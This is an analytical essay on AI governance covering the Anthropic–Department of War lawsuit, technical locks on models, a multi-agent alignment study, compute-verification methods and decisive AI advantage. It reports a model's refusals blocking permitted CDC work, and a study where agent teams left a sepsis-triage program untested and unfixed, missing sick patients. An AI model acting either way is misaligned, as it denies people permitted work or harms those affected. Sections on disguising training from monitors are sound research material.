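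In 2026 a dispute over who should decide how the military may use AI led to a lawsuit between Anthropic and the US defence department, which also calls itself the Department of War. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. By January 2026 the terms for defence work allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. During negotiations over GenAI.mil in autumn 2025, the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

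Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, given the harm a mistake could do, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. It offered to help the department move to another supplier. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth said that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. An official said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told the department it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. If that is accurate, Anthropic was proposing something very close to release authority. The judge found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond the usage limits.

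On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave departments such as defence six months to phase them out. Hegseth then designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. The memorandum supporting the designation warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation.

The evidence on that point favoured Anthropic. The same court found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is running on the department's systems, and cannot see what staff ask it. The limits were "purely contractual". Judge Rita Lin struck down one designation on 27 August as unlawful retaliation for the company's views and blocked the wider bans.

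A month later an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". This does not necessarily contradict the finding in California, because a model trained to refuse certain requests could stop working without anyone at the company intervening. In 2025 an ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped fix the problem. The defence department tests each model before using it, which should catch most such refusals but might miss those that occur only in rare circumstances.

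The department's supporters have an argument that holds even if the supplier has no secret off switch. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, objects to the uncertainty created when the supplier of an essential AI system reserves control over lawful military uses. The supplier's leverage probably comes from being able to withhold its next model, since a military that can't get new models may fall behind within months. An appeals court order from April, excerpted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), noted that the department relied on Anthropic for regular updates.

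The dispute was still unresolved in November. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the court to agree. Neither court has had to decide whether a developer ought to limit military use. Both sides accept that the department may choose another supplier, so even winning completely would not give Anthropic a say over how the military uses AI.

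### Permissive action links for AI

Jason Matheny's proposal for an AI equivalent of the permissive action link (PAL) is attractive because a technical lock would be stronger than a contract, but how well it would work depends on what people want to lock.

| What to lock | How it could work | What could get past it |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Encrypt the file so that it runs only on chips holding the key, and divide the key among several people | A copy made before encryption or taken while the model is running |
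| The chips | Make them stop unless somebody renews a licence | Older chips without the lock |
| A dangerous tool, such as one that launches a cyberattack | Require a second person's code | An agent that writes a similar tool itself |
| A dangerous skill, such as designing nerve agents | Train the model to refuse, and filter its answers | Disguised requests, or further training by someone who has the weights |

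Encrypting a model's weights is the closest AI equivalent to the locks on nuclear weapons. Kennedy wanted those locks to make a stolen bomb useless, and encryption could do the same for a stolen model. It offers no protection once a developer has released the weights openly.

A model's skills are much harder to lock. A permissive action link (PAL) blocks something the warhead needs in order to explode, but a model has no separate component for its knowledge of nerve agents that an engineer could disconnect. A PAL also stays locked for the weapon's whole life unless war comes, while a company has to unlock its model every day for everyone who is supposed to use it. The lock would then stop thieves but not bad decisions by authorised users. Someone would also have to hold the key, and after the events of 2026 the defence department seems very unlikely to accept a lock that only the developer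 could open.

### When a team of AI agents shares the work

Authority can also become unclear when several AI agents divide up a task that a person has approved. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of copies of the same model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000.

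The agents had to choose between meeting the cost target and saving lives, because no program could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. Treatment cost $4,000 per patient and discharge cost $500, so the average cost was at least $1,445 per patient.

In one version, a single agent did all the work, and in the other, a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models but no more than about five for the two least capable. But more capable models did not always do worse in teams. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

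The teams suffered from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem to somebody else. Their agents were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, and so less likely to notice that it missed sick patients. When they did notice, they were less likely to fix the problem, often because it lay outside their assigned part. Across all five models, single agents had a 24-point advantage on the sepsis task, which fell to about 4 points once Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found the harm and tried to repair it. This is good evidence for their explanation, though not proof, and the link was weaker in the news task.

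Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, and neither did telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety or requiring agents to refer concerns to the manager. Appointing one coding agent as safety lead, with responsibility for the whole program and permission to change any part of it, worked better. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a document in which the manager stated, before the work began, what safety required.

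The tasks were artificial and all the models came from Anthropic, so other teams may behave differently. But the rule about referring concerns resembles central release, so its failure is relevant here. A manager can't act on a problem that nobody has looked for. The safety lead could check the result without having to approve each step, which seems a better model for work that goes on all day.

### Could a few companies act as the release authority?

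One might object that control of AI is more centralised than this suggests. A handful of companies make the most capable models, and they can close a customer's account within minutes. Two million people may use GenAI.mil, but they depend on very few suppliers.

Those companies can close accounts, which gives them real power over customers who reach a model through their own servers. But a customer doesn't need approval for each use, as a nuclear crew needs the president's approval to release a weapon, and can continue until the company notices misuse and intervenes. Anthropic could not see misuse on the defence department's systems. Cutting off a hospital or an army also stops its harmless uses, so a company will hesitate to do it.

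A single company's refusal may not matter much, since Hegseth could point to other vendors and anyone can download models about three months behind the best. Cutting off access would be decisive only if the leading companies did it together or a government forced them to. Governments can also press companies to supply their models. Before designating Anthropic a risk, Hegseth warned that he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the national interest, to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

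Because only a few companies build the leading models, central authority is practical for infrequent decisions, such as whether to train a much larger model or release a new one. Those companies together make perhaps a few dozen such decisions a year. A government office could take weeks over each and still keep up, but it would have no say in how millions of people used a model after its release.

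## Arms control: counting stockpiles or monitoring use

A government office can review decisions to train much larger models only if it knows who is training them. It can require companies in its own country to report this, but it can't require a rival state to do so. Arms controllers have long experience of checking on rival states. Most of their nuclear agreements use stock control, which limits how much of something a state holds, as distinct from flow control, which limits what the state does with it over time.

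### How New START counted warheads

New START, which took effect in February 2011, set three limits for the United States and Russia:

- 1,550 deployed warheads
- 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers
- 800 missile launchers and heavy bombers, deployed or not

Each missile counted as the number of warheads it carried, but each bomber counted as one warhead, however many it could carry, because bombers normally carry no nuclear weapons in peacetime and inspectors would have found none to count.

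Twice a year, each side sent the other a full list of its forces. Each missile and bomber had its own identification number, and the owner had to notify the other side when it moved or scrapped one. Each side could also make up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors then picked a missile. The hosts opened its nose, covered the warheads and let the inspectors count the covered objects. This kept the warheads' design secret but still made cheating risky. If one missile in ten carried an undeclared warhead, inspectors who picked ten missiles at random would have about a 65% chance of finding at least one.

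By early 2023 the two sides had made 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications. But the inspections had stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and both sides then stopped sending data.

So when New START expired in February 2026, most of the checking had already ended. The expiry removed the legal limits, the right to resume inspections and both countries' promise not to interfere with each other's monitoring satellites. In *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), SIPRI notes that no agreement has replaced the treaty and expects both countries to deploy more warheads, partly by putting more on each missile. Inspections were used to check how many warheads each missile carried, because satellite images can show silos but not the warheads inside a missile.

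### How the IAEA accounts for nuclear material

In states that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, the IAEA tracks the material that could be used to make them. Its basic unit is the significant quantity, roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make a first bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235.

Inspectors try to detect the loss of enough nuclear material for a weapon before the state could turn it into one. They therefore aim to detect missing separated plutonium within a month, missing plutonium in spent fuel within three months, and missing low-enriched uranium within a year.

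The accounts resemble a shop's:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Material accounting works well at an ordinary power station, where the fuel comes in numbered assemblies, but less well at a plant that dissolves spent fuel to extract plutonium. If the plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. The IAEA adds cameras, seals and more frequent measurements to make up for this. Even in the nuclear field, accounting gets harder as more material passes through a site.

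### Why a count is enough for warheads

A warhead explodes only once, so a state with 1,550 deployed warheads can cause at most 1,550 explosions before it has to load more. Limiting the number of deployed warheads therefore limits both the damage the state can threaten and how many enemy missiles it could hope to destroy in a surprise attack. How crews handle the warheads day to day hardly affects either. The number also changes slowly, because building warheads and loading them onto missiles takes time, so an inspector's accurate count is still mostly accurate a month later.

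A chip can do a new task every second for years. A cap on chips therefore limits how fast their owner can work, but not how much the owner can eventually do or what the work is for.

### Stock and flow in AI

Chips are the most obvious stock in AI. Some proposals Hatz reviewed treat them as the counterpart of fissile material, the uranium or plutonium in a bomb. Model weights are also a stock, but counting copies would be pointless because anyone with the file can make another. The United States created an export-control category for weights in January 2025, as part of a wider rule it never enforced. It removed the category in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

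The flow is what the chips do: training runs, inference and, within inference, particular kinds of task. Its total size is

computation = chips × speed × utilisation × time,

where utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that it achieves in practice. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and runs them at 40% utilisation for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. It performs about 3 × 10²⁶ operations.

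That is enough to train one large model. It is three times the 10²⁶ operations above which developers had to report a training run to the US government under an order in force from October 2023 to January 2025. The data centre could instead spend the 90 days serving users, and an inspector would count the same 100,000 chips. If a model needs 2 × 10¹¹ operations to produce a token, the chips could generate about 17 billion answers of 1,000 tokens every day. Utilisation is usually lower when a model answers users, but even at 10% they could generate more than four billion a day.

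The inspector might also arrive too late. At 40% utilisation, the data centre reaches 10²⁵ operations in less than three days and 10²⁶ in 29 days. EU law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has high-impact capabilities, as Ansari (2026) explains in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest a form of "compute accounting". The data centre would log its jobs, a verifier would check some of them by rerunning them, and the operator would then show that too few chip-hours remained for a forbidden training run. In the paper's example, a forbidden run of 10²⁵ operations would take only about 3% of the data centre's work over 90 days, so the log would have to account for more than 97% of that work.

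### Monitoring what the chips do

Researchers have proposed many ways to monitor this flow. Most fall under four headings.

| Method | What it can see | How an operator might evade it | Cost in privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports from cloud providers | Who rents how many chips, and for how long | Divide the work among providers, or buy chips | Customers' identities and scale of activity |
| Classifying workloads | Whether chips are training a model or doing something else | Disguise the training or falsify the readings | Low, since nobody reads code, data or messages |
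| Mechanisms on chips | The number of operations or, in stronger versions, the code | Tamper with the chips or use older ones | Low for a counter, high for a log of code |
| Inspection of data centres | How many chips there are and, with access to records, which jobs they run | Keep another site secret | High, since visitors might learn designs or steal weights |

Cloud reports would be the easiest to introduce because, as Ansari points out, providers already record chip-hours and network layouts to bill customers and run their services. But each provider sees only its own customers, and a state's own data centres have no outside provider to report on them.

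The evidence on classifying workloads has improved considerably in 2026. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips already produce, such as temperature, power draw and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of chip and trained a classifier to tell whether a chip was training an AI model. The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. They then spent five rounds inventing ways to disguise training and improving the classifier in response. Its accuracy against the hardest disguises was between 43% and 87% when it had not been trained on that type of disguise.

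It also wrongly flagged about 3% of the runs that were not training. If 100,000 chips were all being used to serve customers, a single check at that rate would flag about 3,000 of them. That many false alarms would be tolerable if an alarm led to a closer look, but not if it led straight to an accusation of breaking a treaty.

These readings reach the monitor through software that the operator controls, so a determined state could send false ones. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) bypassed that software by clamping a probe around a chip's power supply cables. From five-second recordings, their classifier separated training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy. They also tested four ways of disguising a workload, each time training the classifier on the other three. It caught three of the disguises at least 99%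 of the time, but the fourth only 48–88% of the time. Adding a rule that looked for a characteristic dip in power raised the rate for the fourth to at least 98%.

The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%, so a cheat would need roughly 1.4 to 3.3 times as many chips to finish in the same time. Even an imperfect monitor could therefore make cheating more expensive. However, Gargiulo and Kulp tested only one chip, and the verifier would have to install the probes inside a rival's data centre and make sure nobody tampered with them.

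A similar problem arose under the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. As Fujimoto and Benz recount, the banned SS-20 looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25, so inspectors measured neutrons from the warheads to tell them apart. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no comparable test for harmful behaviour. The power probe is a partial answer, because training leaves a physical trace. But a model probably draws much the same power whether its task is harmless or harmful. To tell the difference, somebody has to read the messages, which intrudes on privacy far more than measuring electricity does.

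Mechanisms built into chips could be harder to fool. In one design that Ansari describes, a chip would contain thousands of tiny security blocks, each with an allowance that shrinks as the chip works. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1% of an Nvidia H100 chip. But nobody has a working prototype, and Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years and wide deployment another four years. States would also have to trust the manufacturer, and China would have reason to suspect a control device in an American chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) lists untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of this approach.

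Another option is to make the chips bad at one kind of work. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to one another but a very slow connection to the outside. The chips could still send text answers to users, but they could not exchange the large updates needed to train a big model with other groups of chips. Inspectors would need to see the cables but not the code. The limit would weaken if developers found ways to train with less communication, which many are trying to do.

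Inspectors could start visiting data centres now. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes on-site inspection as established but invasive. It also covers a newer, less intrusive location check, which times how long a chip takes to respond to servers at known places. Both methods are mainly for locating chips.

Two other proposals would examine more closely what the chips are doing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes using the data going in and out of a cluster to collect raw evidence of what it computes, leaving others to judge whether the work is allowed. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests having software review the code so that no foreign inspector has to read it, but acknowledges that this can't stop research in a secret data centre.

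Inference is harder to monitor than training, because a large training run happens in one or a few places, while copies of the finished model can run anywhere. Scher and Thiergart see promise in using strong security to keep the weights from leaving a data centre, and then monitoring that site closely. This does not work for a model whose weights anyone can download.

Baker and colleagues are fairly hopeful. They describe six largely independent layers of checks, three technical and three based on people, such as whistleblowers. They expect states could eventually be confident that large-scale AI work follows agreed rules. Until much more research is done, however, they think a state could probably get around the technical layers. Whistleblower programmes could start sooner, though their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. This optimism seems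 about right for large training runs, which need many chips and a skilled staff. It is much less convincing for a rule against a particular use of a finished model, because that use might need only one person and a few chips.

### The American rule on remote access

The United States introduced a control of this general kind on 19 November 2026. Until then, its export rules had mostly applied to the chips themselves. A Chinese company needed a licence to buy an advanced Nvidia chip, but not to rent one in Malaysia over the internet. Since 2009, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, had held that providing cloud computing was not subject to its rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

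Under the new rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that chips will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo, or in Macau. The companies' foreign subsidiaries count too. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) justifies this on the grounds that such computing power can support the "training or running" of advanced models, so the concern covers inference as well as training. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers, because the Bureau considers them less of a threat.

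The rule also applies if the use changes later. If a data centre buys chips to serve European banks and then starts renting them to a Chinese AI developer, it needs a licence, even though the chips haven't moved. Nuclear material accounting has no equivalent, because its inspectors check for missing plutonium rather than changes in who buys a power station's electricity.

According to Morrison Foerster, the threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. That is about 760 H100 chips. The measure covers the first two terms of the formula, chips and speed, but not utilisation or time. At 10¹⁵ operations a second each and 40% utilisation, 760 chips would perform just under 10²⁵ operations in a year. A Chinese developer could therefore do a fair amount of training below the threshold if it ran the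 chips for long enough. It could not avoid the threshold by renting from several connected sites, because the rule adds together data centres that share their work.

Data centres must investigate their customers and who owns them. This may catch a Chinese company renting through a subsidiary, but ownership records don't show whether the customer is running a shopping website or training a model. The rule therefore mainly controls who uses the chips, with one exemption based on what they use them for. It also restricts chips by location, since most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence whatever they plan to do.

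### Nuclear and chemical rules that limit activity

Nuclear arms control has always covered more than stockpiles. A 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and a 1996 treaty, which is still not in force, would ban them underground too. Testing is an activity, and states can limit it without counting warheads.

Test bans work because tests are rare and shake the ground. Even so, a partial limit was much harder to check than a complete ban. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground tests below 150 kilotons. Seismologists could only estimate the size of an explosion from its tremors, and the two governments argued for years about whether Soviet tests had exceeded the limit. The treaty did not enter into force until 1990, after they had agreed on better ways to measure explosions. A limit of 10²⁶ operations on an AI training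 run has the same difficulty, since inspectors would have to estimate the run's size, and they would have no tremors to measure.

IAEA inspectors also monitor plants that run every day. At an enrichment plant, they check both the amount of uranium and how enriched it is. A power station typically needs uranium with 3–5% uranium-235, while weapons designers prefer about 90%, so a measurement shows how close the plant is to making bomb material. The contrast with AI is therefore narrower than stockpiles versus continuous use. Nuclear activities usually leave something an inspector can measure afterwards, while a model's answer may leave only a record that its operator can delete.

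The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 comes closer to what a rule for AI would need. It treats every toxic chemical as a weapon unless the owner holds it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming or medicine, and in types and quantities that fit that purpose. The convention lets a water company keep tanks of chlorine but bans an army from putting chlorine into bombs. Because this definition does not depend on a list of substances, the ban also covers chemicals invented since 1993.

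Counting is still part of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons and had destroyed all of them by July 2023, under international inspection. Inspectors also visit chemical factories, mostly those that handle listed substances above certain amounts.

Syria's case shows the limits of counting stockpiles. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals, but international investigators later concluded that its air force had dropped chlorine on several towns. Removing the declared stock could not prevent this, since any country may own chlorine for civilian use. The attacks were illegal under the convention's purpose test, which bans toxic chemicals intended for use as weapons. Investigators relied on witnesses, samples and the remains of the cylinders to establish what had happened.

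A purpose test for AI would be fairly easy to write, and in one respect it already exists, because the Convention forbids developing chemical weapons by any method, including with the help of a model. The test of quantity might also carry over. If an operator says it uses its chips only to process customers' requests, inspectors would have grounds for asking questions when the chips' power draw looks like training, or when they do far more work than customers could have requested. But an AI attack might leave no physical evidence comparable to a gas cylinder. If a model helped to plan it, the victims might never know, and investigators would need the operator's records.

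### What chip counts can still do

A chip count can show what a country could not have done. A country with 1,000 chips of the kind in the example would need more than three years to perform 10²⁶ operations, even at 100% utilisation. Inspectors who were sure of the count could be sure that the country had not completed such a training run last year, even without knowing what the chips were doing. A cap on chips also slows every use, including those that nobody can monitor, though it slows hospitals and shops as well.

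Counting new chips is unusually practical because few companies can make them. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced logic chips, three firms make the fast memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the chips' finest patterns. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a registered data centre. If tracking failed, governments could stop production at a handful of sites.

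Finding chips already in use is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's estimate that there are 20.2 million advanced AI chips in the world, of which it could trace 15.7 million to the company that owns them. It attributes about 1.1 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China, and the other 3.4 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Most of these owners are probably hiding nothing, but even 1% of those 3.4 million chips would be more than 30,000. Epoch AI also located the buildings for only 15% of all the chips, though it looked only for very large sites.

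Satellites reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips. A site just below that size, running at 40% utilisation, could perform 10²⁵ operations in about a month. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to be the first part of an agreement to fail, as developers learn to build dangerous models with less computation. Small sites look like ordinary buildings, and there are far more of those to search. A fixed cap on chips would also allow more capable models every year, so governments would have to keep lowering it.

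## Would a decisive AI capability be used once or held as a threat?

A hidden data centre would be most alarming if it could produce a decisive capability, one that would let its owner overcome or disarm every rival. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the resulting position a decisive strategic advantage, which he defined as requiring advantages sufficient for "complete world domination" (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, *Against racing to AGI*, 2025). Being able to destroy a rival is not enough if the rival can retaliate, so *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that AI would have to undermine a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation.

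No AI system can do this today. If one could, it might be an exception to the claim that AI is valuable mainly when it is used.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) also describes a lesser advantage, "subnuclear dominance", which a state might gain from, for example, a cyberweapon that could suddenly shut down a rival's critical infrastructure. This is probably easier to achieve, but the rival would still have its nuclear weapons.

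### What it would take to disarm a nuclear power

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, lists what a successful counterforce attack would have to do, all at about the same time:

- stop the victim from launching on warning
- find and destroy its submarines
- find and destroy its mobile launchers
- destroy its silos
- shoot down any missiles that survive
- overcome the attacker's own reluctance to use nuclear weapons

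A small failure could be disastrous for the attacker. Suppose the victim has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95% chance of finding each one. The chance of finding all ten is only about 60%, and raising it to 99% would require a 99.9% chance for each. If one missed submarine fired 100 warheads and missile defences stopped 95 of them, five would get through.

Pimpale thinks cost, rather than physics, has prevented such an attack so far, and that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and build. Radar satellites could then look for the wakes of moving submarines, laser satellites could see up to 200 metres underwater in clear weather, and underwater drones could follow what the satellites found. Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit could stop surviving missiles. More accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, which Pimpale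 expects would reduce deaths from millions to tens of thousands.

The tenfold saving is the weakest part of the argument. Pimpale cites the accounts of two rocket companies, which spend 49–69% of their money on research, development and administration. If AI did all of that work for nothing, costs would fall by a factor of two to three. For a tenfold saving, production would also have to become much cheaper. That is possible, since a satellite part that sells for $100,000 may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of materials, and much of the rest pays for design and testing. But even a tenfold saving may not be enough. In Pimpale's illustration, a $10 million interceptor stops a $1 million missile, so a tenfold saving would only make their costs equal. The illustration of a profitable defence assumes a $100,000 interceptor, a hundredfold saving.

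The Modern War Institute article on AI and nuclear deterrence replies that AI would help the side hiding as well as the side searching. Underwater drones could imitate a submarine's signature, and hackers could insert false images into a satellite feed. Both armies in Ukraine already use large numbers of decoys. If ten submarines were at sea among 90 convincing decoys, an attacker would have to track and destroy 100 targets.

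The size of the lead probably determines which side gains more. Pimpale assumes the lagging state's costs stay the same. But a state three or four months behind in AI would get most of the same savings on its decoys, while the satellites would take years to build. The argument is more worrying if one state stays several years ahead, or if its AI finds a way to disable missiles or their command system with software alone.

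### Strike, threaten, or never have to choose

Suppose, despite these doubts, that one state could disarm all its rivals for some months, but did not know how many. The case for using the capability at once has four premises:

1. A strike now would leave every rival unable to retaliate.
2. The advantage will end, and the owner cannot tell when.
3. A rival may then gain the same advantage and use it.
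4. The owner would rather bear the deaths, the hostility and the risk of failure than that danger.

In the model of when to use a capability, the second premise means low persistence, which lowers the threshold for use. The owner would find the first premise hardest to be sure of. Holmes (2020) observes in *Article Review 145* that a weapon kept entirely secret may perform badly if nobody has practised with it in realistic conditions. Nobody could rehearse disarming Russia, and a leader who was 90% sure of success would be accepting a 10% chance of nuclear retaliation.

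The case for holding the capability as a threat begins with that danger. Its premises are that rivals would rather make concessions than lose their nuclear forces, and that the owner would rather have the concessions than take the risk of a strike. Pimpale expects a state in this position to have enormous leverage even if it never uses a nuclear weapon. Schelling's conditions for a successful threat apply here too, and a fading AI advantage makes four things especially difficult:

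- Rivals have to see that the capability exists.
- Showing it must not let them defeat it.
- It has to last long enough for them to give in.
- They have to believe that the owner will not use it anyway.

The owner might also never face the choice. If the advantage consists of better satellites, cheaper interceptors, quicker intelligence work and a larger economy, it builds up gradually through ordinary use of AI. The owner benefits from each improvement as it arrives, and rivals respond before the rest arrive. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that if AI spread gradually through economies, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, the leading state would not necessarily gain a decisive military advantage.

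Pimpale's scenario is more alarming but works in much the same way. Engineers would use AI every day to design and build the satellites and interceptors. The state would hold the finished hardware in reserve while the AI stayed in constant use.

This answer fails if progress is sudden. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks a lead of months could be decisive if AI research rapidly accelerated itself. Rivals would then have little time to respond. A capability that needs new factories and launch sites would still arrive slowly enough for others to notice, so a sudden advantage would most likely be software.

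### Showing a capability without spoiling it

In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life if anyone attacks, but has not yet told anyone about it. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) uses the film to explain a real problem. A secret weapon deters nobody, but some weapons stop working once the enemy knows about them. A state could announce that it has such a weapon and keep the details secret, but its rival may not believe it.

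Green and Long suggest that whether a state reveals a capability or keeps it secret should depend on whether the state could replace it and how easily the enemy could counter it. According to East German intelligence, the United States developed a programme called CANOPY WING in the early 1980s to interfere with Soviet command systems. Secrecy made sense because the capability was hard to replace and the Soviets could probably have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily. In 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, the United States revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air defence communications. It had other ways of listening, and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to be slow to change their procedures.

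The journal article *Conceal or Reveal?* finds that states in a long rivalry reveal more than earlier scholars thought, because they gain politically by looking strong. CSIS's *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* adds that a state might reveal a secret capability in a crisis as a substitute for military action, to reduce the risk when each side is testing the other's resolve, or to make up for weakness on the battlefield.

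A state can sometimes show what a weapon does while hiding how it works. Green and Long think the United States did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s. It let the Soviets learn that the aircraft were hard to detect but fed them misleading technical information. As late as 1988, the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter the aircraft.

### An attack that stopped being useful when it was published

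A case from cryptography shows how difficult this may be with software. HAWK was a digital signature scheme, a way to prove who a message or program came from, and it was meant to resist future quantum computers. In May 2026 the US standards agency, NIST, selected it for the third round of a competition. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, found an improved attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. The attack cut the work needed to recover a secret key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions were still impractical to break, but users would have needed keys twice as big to get the promised security.

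Anthropic published the attack on HAWK on 28 July. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to the timeline in *On AI & Cryptanalysis* by Saarinen (2026), and NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* confirms the withdrawal. Publishing the attack would have ended any hope Anthropic had of using it on anyone.

The response was quicker and easier than it would be for a more serious weakness. Anthropic had told the designers about the attack in June, so they had already had weeks to think about it. Withdrawing HAWK also disrupted no one, because nobody had deployed it. If billions of devices had relied on it, replacing it could have taken years, and the attack would have stayed useful against the owners who were slowest to switch.

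A rival would have had good reason to doubt a claim without proof. On 25 June, other researchers had published what they thought might be a much faster attack on HAWK, but the attack relied on four unproven assumptions. Saarinen spent about two days testing it with AI models and found that one of the assumptions did not hold up.

An attacker could have forged a signature to prove that it could break HAWK's smallest version, while keeping its method secret. But that secrecy would not have preserved the attack, because HAWK's designers could have abandoned the scheme without knowing how the forgery worked. Hiding the method works better when the victim can't quickly replace what is vulnerable, as with a navy that learns its submarines can be detected.

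Secrecy might not have preserved the attack for long either. Cong Ling, a cryptographer who worked on the June paper, wrote that the group had proposed another method earlier in the year that might also weaken HAWK, and that AI had outpaced them. With several teams so close, one might have found a similar attack within months.

Because the model can keep finding such attacks, its owner could reveal a few to prove what the model can do, as Anthropic has done with its public releases. This would persuade rivals that the model is dangerous, but they would also start searching their own systems for flaws. The demonstration would deter them only if they expected to miss important flaws.

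### How long the threat lasts, and what happens if rivals give in

If the owner's advantage has a 20% chance of ending each month, it lasts five months on average but has a 49% chance of ending within three. A rival that receives a demand can stall by agreeing to talks and asking for details. If the rival expects delay to work, a threat based on such a short-lived advantage gains the owner little. But the owner also knows that delay helps the rival, so each month of talks gives it another reason to strike while it can.

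Rivals may also act before the capability is ready. Suppose a state would lose 1,000 units if the owner disarmed it, and 400 if it launched a preventive attack and fought the war that followed. If the attack were certain to remove the danger, the state would do better to wait only if it put the chance of being disarmed below 40%.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could make such a rival feel safer. They see two main difficulties. Promises that are believable today might mean little once the United States had far more power, because it would lose so little by breaking them compared with what it could gain. And even a rival that trusted the current president could fear the next one, or fear that power would change the current one.

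A president could publicly promise not to threaten other countries' survival, but American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States benefited. Patell and Guest therefore also consider what they call foreclosure guarantees, which would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to threaten a rival's survival. These would be more convincing, but several depend on technology that does not exist.

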